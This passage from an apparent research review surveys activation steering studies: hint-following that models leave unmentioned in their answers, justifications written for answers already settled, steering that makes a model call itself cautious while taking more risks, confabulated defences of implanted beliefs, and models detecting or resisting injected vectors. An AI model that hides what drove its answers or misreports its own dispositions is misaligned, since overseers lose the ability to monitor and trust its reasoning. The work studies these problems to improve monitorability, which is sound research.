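A long chain of thought also gives steering more tokens to act on, and each steered sentence becomes context for the next. In one model, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that later steering had less effect when the model had written its earlier reasoning without steering, and more effect when it had written that reasoning under steering. This fits the result for Qwen3-4B but not the one for GPT-OSS-20B, which also wrote its reasoning under steering. The comparison within Qwen3-4B is cleaner because it holds the model constant,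 but it covers only one small model. Running both sets of tasks on the same reasoning models would show how much each difference matters.

### How often unsteered models leave out the real reason

Unsteered models also give incomplete or false reasons. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier and a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer.

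Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 hint-following cases by where such words appeared. They appeared only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

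Keyword matching is a crude measure. The keyword lists miss paraphrases and include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which may appear in long reasoning for other reasons. A short answer that omits the hint is also less misleading than a long explanation that gives a different reason.

Young's main measure was an LLM judge that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found that models acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of cases overall, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier, which looked for set phrases first, put the overall figure at 82.6 percent. The two differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion, with the judge finding acknowledgment in 53.9 percent of cases and the second classifier in 97.3 percent. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge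 often found no sign that the answer relied on that opinion.

These rates are not directly comparable with steering results, because a hint is in the prompt, where the model can quote it, while a steering vector does not appear in the text. Whether models can detect a vector at all is a separate question about introspection.

### Answers that come before their reasons

Steering could create unfaithful reasoning, or it could expose an existing tendency to justify answers the model has already settled on. Several studies of unsteered models support the second possibility. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured how the probability of each answer changed between reasoning steps. Models often moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Cutting the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 percent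 with little effect on performance. The steps before that point still seem to have mattered, so the result doesn't show that the whole chain of thought is irrelevant to the answer.

In some cases, the model gives the answer a high probability from the start of its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps.

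But the calculation it wrote out gave 0.5 meters per second instead of 1.58. In a second example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model had a probability of 0.97 for its final answer from the first step, then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic that changed almost nothing.

An early answer can also be wrong without steering. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Adding a thinking phase barely helped. In one reply, the model weighed walking speed, weather and effort, briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, and never settled where the car was.

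Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret Qwen3-8B's activations just before it gave its recommendation. The second model's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving, compared with only 17 percent of the time on unrelated prompts. The result is preliminary because the sample is small and the second model's output depends on how the question is worded. With one wording, it identified the answer in only 2 of 16 cases, even when the activations included those of the answer itself.

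These studies suggest that steering often exploits a model's existing tendency to justify its first answer. When that answer is right, the justification can be true and the tendency goes unnoticed. If a steering vector replaces the right answer with a wrong one, the model has no true justification to give. Cox and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that keeping the first answer is efficient when a model is confident.

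But steering also adds faults. The high share of incoherent replies suggests damage beyond ordinary justification, and steering at the answer tokens can separate a conclusion from its reasons in a way that may rarely happen naturally. Hallucination was more common on the logic questions, where the models' answers were less settled in advance. The evidence that steering exposes what models already do is therefore strongest for questions a model can answer without reasoning. A stronger test would compare steered errors with unsteered errors in which a probe had already detected the same wrong answer.

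### What models report about themselves

Besides giving reasons, models can describe their own dispositions, and these descriptions should correspond to how they behave. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes what a model says about its appetite for risk and how much risk it takes. They steered four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models answered two personality questionnaires and played two games in which continuing raises both the reward and the chance of losing it.

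Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality traits clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behavior in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed behavior in all 16 tests but changed self-reports only weakly. Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" affected both, but only 32 percent of their effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities.

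The directions that moved behavior were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-reports, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them. With B for a behavior direction and S for a self-report direction, the mixture before rescaling is:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

The weight β ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and s is either 1 or −1. With s = 1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 percent of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

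The researchers chose directions that strongly affected one measure and barely affected the other, which made it easier to move the two in opposite directions. They also measured single choices, not long tasks. Still, the result shows that a self-report can change with no matching change in behavior, so self-reports are weak evidence of how steering has altered a model. Correcting the model may not restore an accurate account either. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that reasoning models often defended an implanted false belief with invented explanations, even when the prompt contradicted it.

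### Steering toward faithful reasons

Steering can also push a model to disclose more. An earlier study by Occhipinti and colleagues (2026) reported that steering made as much as 46 percent of unfaithful reasoning monitorable again, with side effects below 5 percent. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how well such steering carries over to other models, questions and hints.

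Researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue toward a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. One of their steering vectors was the difference between the mean activations for reasoning that mentions the cue and for reasoning that does not. They measured hidden cue use as the share of replies choosing the cued answer that never mentioned the cue.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, and mainly on MMLU. On that test, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned the professor from 62 to 89 percent and cut hidden cue use from 31 to 5 percent. The model chose the cued answer about as often as before (35 percent of the time, compared with 32 before), so the vector did not make the cue much more persuasive. Each test set had only 129 to 165 questions, so the drop in hidden cue use was from roughly 15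 replies to 2 or 3.

The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On the GPQA science questions, 22 percent of Gemma 3 12B's replies began to mention the professor under steering and 16 percent stopped, a net gain of 6 points. Where steering worked, a vector built from one cue worked about as well on another, and so did one optimized toward a general sentence about considering the hints in a problem. Steering lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and raised the share of looping or incoherent replies by 2 to 3 points on average.

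The vector seems to make the model discuss the cue whether or not the cue decided the answer. The MMLU averages imply that mentions rose from about 59 to 86 percent among replies that did not choose the cued answer, and from 69 to 95 percent among those that did. The added mentions would still help someone looking for hidden influences, but they would not show which of the mentioned factors had an effect. A single LLM judge produced the labels, and nobody checked it against human ratings. The researchers also chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so the differences between question sets may partly reflect the layer.

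## Whether models notice and counteract steering

A steering vector doesn't always have its full effect. Later layers may automatically offset part of that effect. A model may also go off topic for a few sentences, write something like "wait, that's not right" and return to the question. Some models, when asked, report that something has altered their activations. Each of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

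### Compensation inside the network

The idea that a network repairs itself comes from ablation experiments. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model by replacing the layer's output with its output for a different prompt. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer, they computed the direct effect, the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token.

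If nothing else changed, disabling a layer would lower the top token's logit by the layer's direct effect. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the logit fell by much less. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally push the logit down, pushed it down less. Together these changes offset about 70 percent of the expected drop.

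Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text when they disabled single attention heads in several families of models. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so disabling the head raised the correct token's logit.

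Some of this self-repair is a by-product of the arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. Disabling a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair on average. They attribute another part to anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Deleting the earlier component removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. This looks like a repair of 0.7x, although no component took over the lost work.

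Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general, and that the size of the apparent repair depends on how far the ablation pushes. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Every true statement had a false counterpart with the same wording except for the asserted fact. The researchers could therefore set a neuron to its value on either statement, to a value in between, or to one further out. They call the position on this scale the dose:

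λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter sets, m is the midpoint between the neuron's two natural values, and Δ is the neuron's value on the counterpart minus its value on the original statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron in its normal state, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the counterpart's.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, gives the true statement a dose of −2, which inserts twice the normal signal for "false" instead of only removing the signal for "true". On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal it was supposed to remove.

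Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 downstream neurons and directions supported the verdict at various doses. For 68 of them, the contribution E changed with the dose along an approximately straight line:

E = own + γλ

The slope γ was negative for 52 of the 68, and the researchers call these 52 counterweights. As the signal weakened, they opposed the verdict less or supported it more. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each contribution's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend or a jump rather than a straight line.

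This is good evidence that apparent repair can occur without any component detecting damage, but it covers only one type of question and one output token. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for their association with words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may be unusual. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same law. These tests do not establish the claim that one mechanism explains all self-repair.

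A steering vector usually adds a signal instead of deleting one. If the same linear opposition applies, counterweights would cancel a roughly fixed share of what the vector adds, so a stronger vector would still have a stronger effect. No part of the network would need to detect that the signal was foreign. Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the base versions of their models, so counterweights alone are unlikely to explain why Macocco and colleagues could steer base models much more easily than instruction-tuned ones.

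### Restarting in the middle of a reply

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied recovery that is visible in a model's output. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it toward a feature for body positions throughout its response. The model began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a more relevant explanation of probability, which still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

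They tested five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 38 everyday requests, such as how to organize a closet. For each reply, they steered toward a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the request. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt. An LLM judge counted a new attempt only when the model explicitly started over.

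Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered replies. About half of the restarts improved the reply, so the model visibly recovered in 3.8 percent of steered replies. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1 percent. No model restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate, 3.6 percent of 278 replies, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

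The recovery rate depends on the setup. McKenzie and colleagues chose to steer at layer 33 partly because recoveries were clearer there than at layer 50, where the autoencoder was trained. When they applied the same strengths to all features, recovery peaked at only 1.0 percent. They also used a mild penalty on repeated tokens, which could help a reply leave an off-topic subject. But the judge missed any recovery without an explicit restart. A second judge, meant to catch gradual recoveries, was unreliable and gave scores of 8 or more out of 10 to replies that a human rated 3.3 on average.

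To find features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired each request with its own unsteered reply and then with a reply to a different request. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Some of the features' automatic labels sound relevant, such as one for hesitation and uncertainty, but others concern definitions or document formatting. The researchers then removed these features' contributions while the model generated steered replies.

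| Condition | Replies with a restart | Replies improved by a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests, no deletion | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original requests, 26 features deleted | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original requests, 26 random features deleted | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New requests, no deletion | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New requests, 26 features deleted | 5.9% | 3.8% |

Deleting the 26 features cut restarts on the original requests by 25 percent and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Deleting random features matched for how often and how strongly they were active did not reduce restarts, so the reduction is probably specific to the selected features. Three quarters of the restarts remained, so most of them don't depend on these features.

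The 20 new requests are a weaker check. McKenzie and colleagues report reductions of 30 to 45 percent on them, but deleting all 26 features together reduced successful restarts by about a quarter, from 12 replies to 9. Deleting only the 18 features that were more active in mismatched pairs had a similar effect to deleting only the other 8. If the features simply detected off-topic text, only deleting the 18 should have had an effect.

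Instructing the model to correct itself had a much larger effect than deleting features. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed that it was drifting, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making each one more likely to succeed.

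### What pulls the reply back

When a steered model restarts its reply, it might be monitoring its internal state, or it might only be responding to the off-topic text it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the openings of steered, off-topic replies as the start of its own reply. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the reply. With steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of replies to the same requests, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. Steering makes restarts rarer, perhaps because the steering vector makes the off-topic text a more likely continuation.

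It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the vector is still steering it away. The researchers compared relevance scores for 447 recoveries. Steered replies with no on-topic text before them scored 8.7. Steered replies that followed an on-topic passage, matched in length to the model's own text after the correction, scored 30.4. The model's own text after the correction scored 54.5. On-topic context thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5.

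McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may provide better context than a general on-topic passage, the restart may engage other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the disturbance itself to identify what to suppress.

The remaining gap may also be partly a selection effect. By the study's definition, a restart counts as a recovery only if it improved the reply, so the naturally corrected text came only from successes, while the comparison continuations included failures. A fairer test would sample new continuations from just after the words "Wait, I made a mistake!", with steering on, and score all of them.

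The user's request stays in the context throughout steering, so the model can draw on it at every token. The recoveries are therefore not evidence that the model kept its original aim in some form that survived the steering. They do show that the request still affects the output, though the score of 8.7 suggests that this effect is usually too weak without on-topic text to support it. The simplest account is that off-topic text triggers a restart, the restart produces a few relevant sentences, and those sentences together with the request outweigh the vector. Internal monitoring may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain these results.

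### Reporting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in late 2025) tested whether models can report a steering vector before it shows in their text. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject thoughts into them and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, he steered the model with a vector for a single word, such as "dust" or "poetry". He computed the vector by taking the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average activation for other words.

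A report counted only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injection, and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the injected word, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 met all these conditions in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. In most failures, the model did not report an injection, even when the vector clearly affected its words. One reply read "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the text, which often became garbled.

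The result also depended on telling the model about injections. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 steered replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. A model may therefore be steered without mentioning it. Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it can invent details about how the injected thought feels, and nobody can check those descriptions.

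Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge its own output. He gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If he had added a "bread" vector to the activations at the sentence, the model more often claimed it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect.

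The model's judgment therefore depends partly on activations from before the answer, not only on how well the word fits the text. This may be one way models recognize inserted text. It also means that steering can make a model misreport which words it intended.

### Rival explanations for the reports

Lindsey tested whether the injected vector simply makes "yes" more likely by asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The injections did not produce more affirmative answers. This control is useful but imperfect, since the answer to an obvious question may be harder to sway than an answer about the model's own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found, in open-weight models, that a direct link between the vectors and affirmative answers could not explain detection.

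A vector for "poetry" might also make the model claim an injection because the claim lets it write about poetry. Lindsey changed the prompt to have the model discuss a concept of its choice if it reported no injection, so it could write about the injected concept either way. The detection rate stayed about the same, at 18 percent of 50 trials.

Anomaly detection is harder to rule out. A model might detect that its processing is unusual without detecting that someone changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to the input. They argue that introspection requires both privileged access (information not available from the input) and a second-order representation (one of the model's own internal state, not just the subject of the task). They conclude that the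 evidence for introspection is insufficient by this standard.

Some of Lindsey's results are consistent with anomaly detection. The model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which represent no known concept, though only at a much higher strength. The words it named on those trials followed no clear pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examined detection and identification separately in a Qwen and a Llama model and argues that the ability to detect an injection does not depend on its content.

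But models do identify the injected concept some of the time, so the disturbance can't be pure noise to them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept was injected, and 1.05 bits with a more favorable prompt. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9).

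A simpler explanation than introspection is still possible. The model could detect an anomaly, begin to report it, and then name the concept "poetry" only because the vector for "poetry" makes that word more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports part of this explanation, since it found that detection and identification rely on largely separate mechanisms. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of a second-order representation.

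Training and prompting also affect whether a model reports what it detects. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model usually denied any injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. Prompting it with a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the directions responsible for refusals improved detection by 53 percent without meaningfully increasing false reports. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a learned tendency to deny, so comparing models by their reports doesn't show which one has more information about its own states.

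Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature setting could appear to introspect under a looser definition without meeting this one.

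In his review *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), Shiller reproduced the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He also notes that outsiders cannot directly examine the leading companies' own models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection, and argues that researchers with access should show that those models are different.

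That is a reasonable conclusion about introspection, but establishing detection requires less evidence. Several experiments show that some models can detect when a steering vector has disturbed their activations, whatever the mechanism. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a steered model has no information about the intervention.

### Detection without resistance

Training can make detection far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9 percent to 95.5 percent. The trained model named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time and never reported an injection when there was none.

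The training taught the models to recognize steering in certain directions, not steering in general. In Gemma 2 9B, detection ranged from 64 to 96 percent for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, even if a different method had produced them. It was at most 9 percent for vectors that pointed elsewhere. The experiments also injected each vector at a single token of the prompt, while most steering continues throughout the reply.

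Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. The experimenters steered the models toward a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. The table shows how often the models gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
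| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Some of this increase occurred because the trained models stayed fluent. At the highest strength, 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, and garbled text rarely contains the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce.

Fine-tuning also did general damage. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 percent. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the originals therefore can't separate this damage from any effect of detection.

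The internal measurements suggest why a model can report a vector and still follow it. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors for different concepts gradually turned toward one shared direction as they passed through the later layers. This direction triggered the report, while the vector's effect on the answer continued separately. The model had been trained to report injections but not to answer correctly under steering. McKenzie and colleagues propose training models under active steering to produce lasting resistance. This would also test whether a model can learn to use what it detects.

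## Probing for suppressed content inside the model

Suppose an experimenter steers a model away from rivers and asks it about Lisbon. The reply covers trams, tiles and the castle but doesn't mention the Tagus. The model may no longer represent the river internally, or it may still represent the river but not write about it. The reply looks the same in both cases, so to tell which happened, researchers have to examine the activations or try to get the model to mention the river.

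### Readable, used and recoverable

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier to detect the content in the activations, then apply it during suppression | The content is readable |
| Effect on later text | Change the internal signal and check whether later text changes to match | The model uses the content |
| Recovery | Undo the suppression with a small change and check whether the content returns only where it belongs | The content was suppressed, not removed |

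Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so the probe can detect information that the model's later layers don't use. A simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

A token ban doesn't change the activations at the step where it is applied, because the software applies it after the network has computed the logits. If the model was about to choose "river", the activations that made that word likely are still there. The ban affects activations only at later steps, through the different word now in the context. Activation steering intervenes before the logits are computed, so what survives depends on the layer and the direction. Even after a direction is deleted, other directions may carry the same information, and later layers may offset part of the change.

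Shih, Winnicki and Darve (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026) show how to test whether a model uses information that a probe can read. They fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. A probe could read this bit easily, but that showed little because the bit was also written in the text at that position.

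The researchers then left the text alone and changed only the activation at that token:

z′ = z + P(μ_new − μ_old)

Here z is the activation, μ_old and μ_new are the average activations for the original state and for the state with the bit flipped, and P keeps only 16 directions that separate the two values of the bit. The model's next state followed the edited bit in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent for equally complex edits in random directions. When the researchers also changed the next move, the result usually changed as the rules required, so the edit had given the model a value to compute with rather than simply pushing it toward a fixed answer.

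### Telling a model not to mention something

Much of the research on suppressed concepts uses instructions instead of steering. In people, trying not to think of a white bear can make the thought more persistent, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" with no further instruction, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They trained probes on sentences with and without each of 17 concepts, and excluded replies that mentioned a forbidden concept.

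The concept was most readable when it was requested in the prompt, less readable when it was forbidden, and far less readable when it was absent. At the last token, the gap between forbidden and absent concepts peaked at 0.28 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, in layer 3, and shrank in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, it peaked at 0.63 and stayed large through most of the network.

That average appears to include the tokens of the instruction, which contain the words "white bear", so the probe may be detecting the prompt's content. An instruction that only described "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" also raised the score. This rules out simple word matching, but the description still conveys the concept. The signal at the last token, which better indicates what the model carries into its reply, is weaker.

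Lindsey found the same order in Claude models while they wrote an unrelated sentence. The models represented a word most strongly when told to think about it, less strongly when told not to, and least strongly in the baseline.

In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, the forbidden names appeared in 10 percent of replies to the plain prompts and in none of the replies under the ban. Yet replies under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. This similarity may come from a persistent internal representation of the concept, or the instruction may have raised the subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational because they did not change the representation to see whether the replies would change.

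Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that language models do show ironic rebound. They tested nine open models with prompts such as "Write about a trip to Paris. Do not mention the Eiffel", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token:

rebound = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

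Rebound was strongest when the text in between was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or negative rebound.

The two studies disagree mainly because they use different baselines. A word is usually more likely shortly after it has appeared than a thousand tokens later, whether or not the prompt forbids it. For example, a word might have a probability of 4 percent after a request to include it, but 2 percent after a ban, falling to 0.5 percent after a long text. Mann and colleagues' formula compares the last two figures and would give a rebound of 2 bits, even though the ban made the word half as likely as the request did. Ramnauth and Scassellati count rebound only if a forbidden concept is more readable than a requested one, and they did not consistently find this.

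The studies also differ in that one measures the probability of a word and the other measures how readable a concept is inside the model. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, are base models that were not trained to follow instructions. They may process a ban on mentioning the Eiffel Tower much like any other text about the Eiffel Tower. The findings are compatible if naming a concept makes it more available and forbidding it reverses only part of that effect.

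Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. This shows that particular parts of the network affect the forbidden word's probability, which a probe cannot show.

A ban on a word also fails more often when the word was likely to begin with. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models broke a single-word ban in 5 percent of low-pressure cases and 44 percent of high-pressure ones. Pressure is presumably the word's probability without the ban, below 0.2 in the low-pressure cases and at least 0.8 in the high-pressure ones. If so, even the 44 percent is not a rebound, because the word would have appeared far more often without the ban.

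All of these studies concern instructions, so they apply to steering only by analogy. An instruction puts the forbidden concept into the context, and the model has to process it to avoid it, whereas a token ban or a steering vector gives the model no such description. A concept that stays readable under an instruction might not under steering.

### One game, three kinds of restriction

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared instructions with steering on the same task. The task used 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related words. Gemma 3 4B wrote the descriptions under an instruction, under a token ban, or with activation steering away from sparse autoencoder features for the forbidden words. The steered model received no list of forbidden words. To measure how well a description conveyed its target, the researchers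 checked whether a second copy of the model ranked the target's first token among its ten most likely guesses.

| Condition | Descriptions that followed the rules | Target among the ten likeliest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | – |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Ban, going back after each violation | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Activation steering | 55.7% | 21.1% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserved the associations needed for a good description. But over 40 percent of the steered descriptions broke the rules, and the forbidden words are usually the best clues. Human guessers, who also saw descriptions by GPT-OSS-20B, identified 38 percent of targets under bans, 31 percent under steering and 23 percent under instructions. These percentages fit counts of 24 out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64, so the differences could be due to chance.

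The clearer result is that a text can still convey an idea when the most obvious words for it are banned. The low compliance under steering also illustrates the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. The researchers chose the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, but that feature may have little influence on whether the model writes the word.

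### A signal below the threshold

*Hidden not Deleted* shows how an output can be zero while the signal behind it remains in the network. It uses a tiny network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features from them. Each output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant, called the bias, or zero if that total is negative.

Suppose feature B adds 0.9 to an output's total when present and nothing when absent. With a bias of −0.1, the output is 0.8 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. If training lowers the bias to −1.2, the totals become −0.3 and −1.2. They still differ by 0.9, but both are below the threshold of 0, so the output is 0 either way.

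The researchers trained 100 such networks to suppress B while keeping the part that encodes the inputs fixed. Afterwards, B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance (AUC 0.505). Restoring B's original bias raised the AUC to 0.815. Recovery was only partial, since the restored output detected 35.5 percent of inputs with B at a threshold with about 1 percent false alarms.

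Another attempted repair shows why recovery tests need inputs without the target. Replacing each negative total with its absolute value increased B's output on inputs with B, but the output was even larger on inputs without B, and the AUC fell to 0.159. Testing only inputs with B would have made this look like recovery.

A logit penalty, like the lowered bias, subtracts a constant from an output, but logits have no threshold at zero. A finite penalty therefore preserves the differences between a token's logits in different contexts, and anyone who knows the penalty can add it back. A version of the small network with a smoother output function behaved similarly. Suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUC stayed at 0.85.

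Recovery failed when the encoding part could also change during suppression. With both parts learning at the same rate, restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.501, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe still reached 0.722, so some information remained, but a small amount of added noise hid it.

The mechanism is exact only for this network. The inputs are synthetic, repairing the bias requires a saved copy of its old value, and fixing the encoder guarantees that the representation survives. *Hidden not Deleted* does not show that language models suppress content in the same way. The fixed-encoder case is the closer analogy for steering, because steering does not change the weights.

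### Stored knowledge and training pressure

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) points out that steering does not remove knowledge stored in the weights. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can run them without the intervention. The paper also says that such interventions leave internal representations unaltered, but activation steering does alter them.

Their own method builds the suppression into the weights. It finds sparse autoencoder features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then fine-tunes the model to keep their activity low on hazardous text. Other training terms keep the model's activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, close to guessing among four options. Accuracy on ordinary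 biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent.

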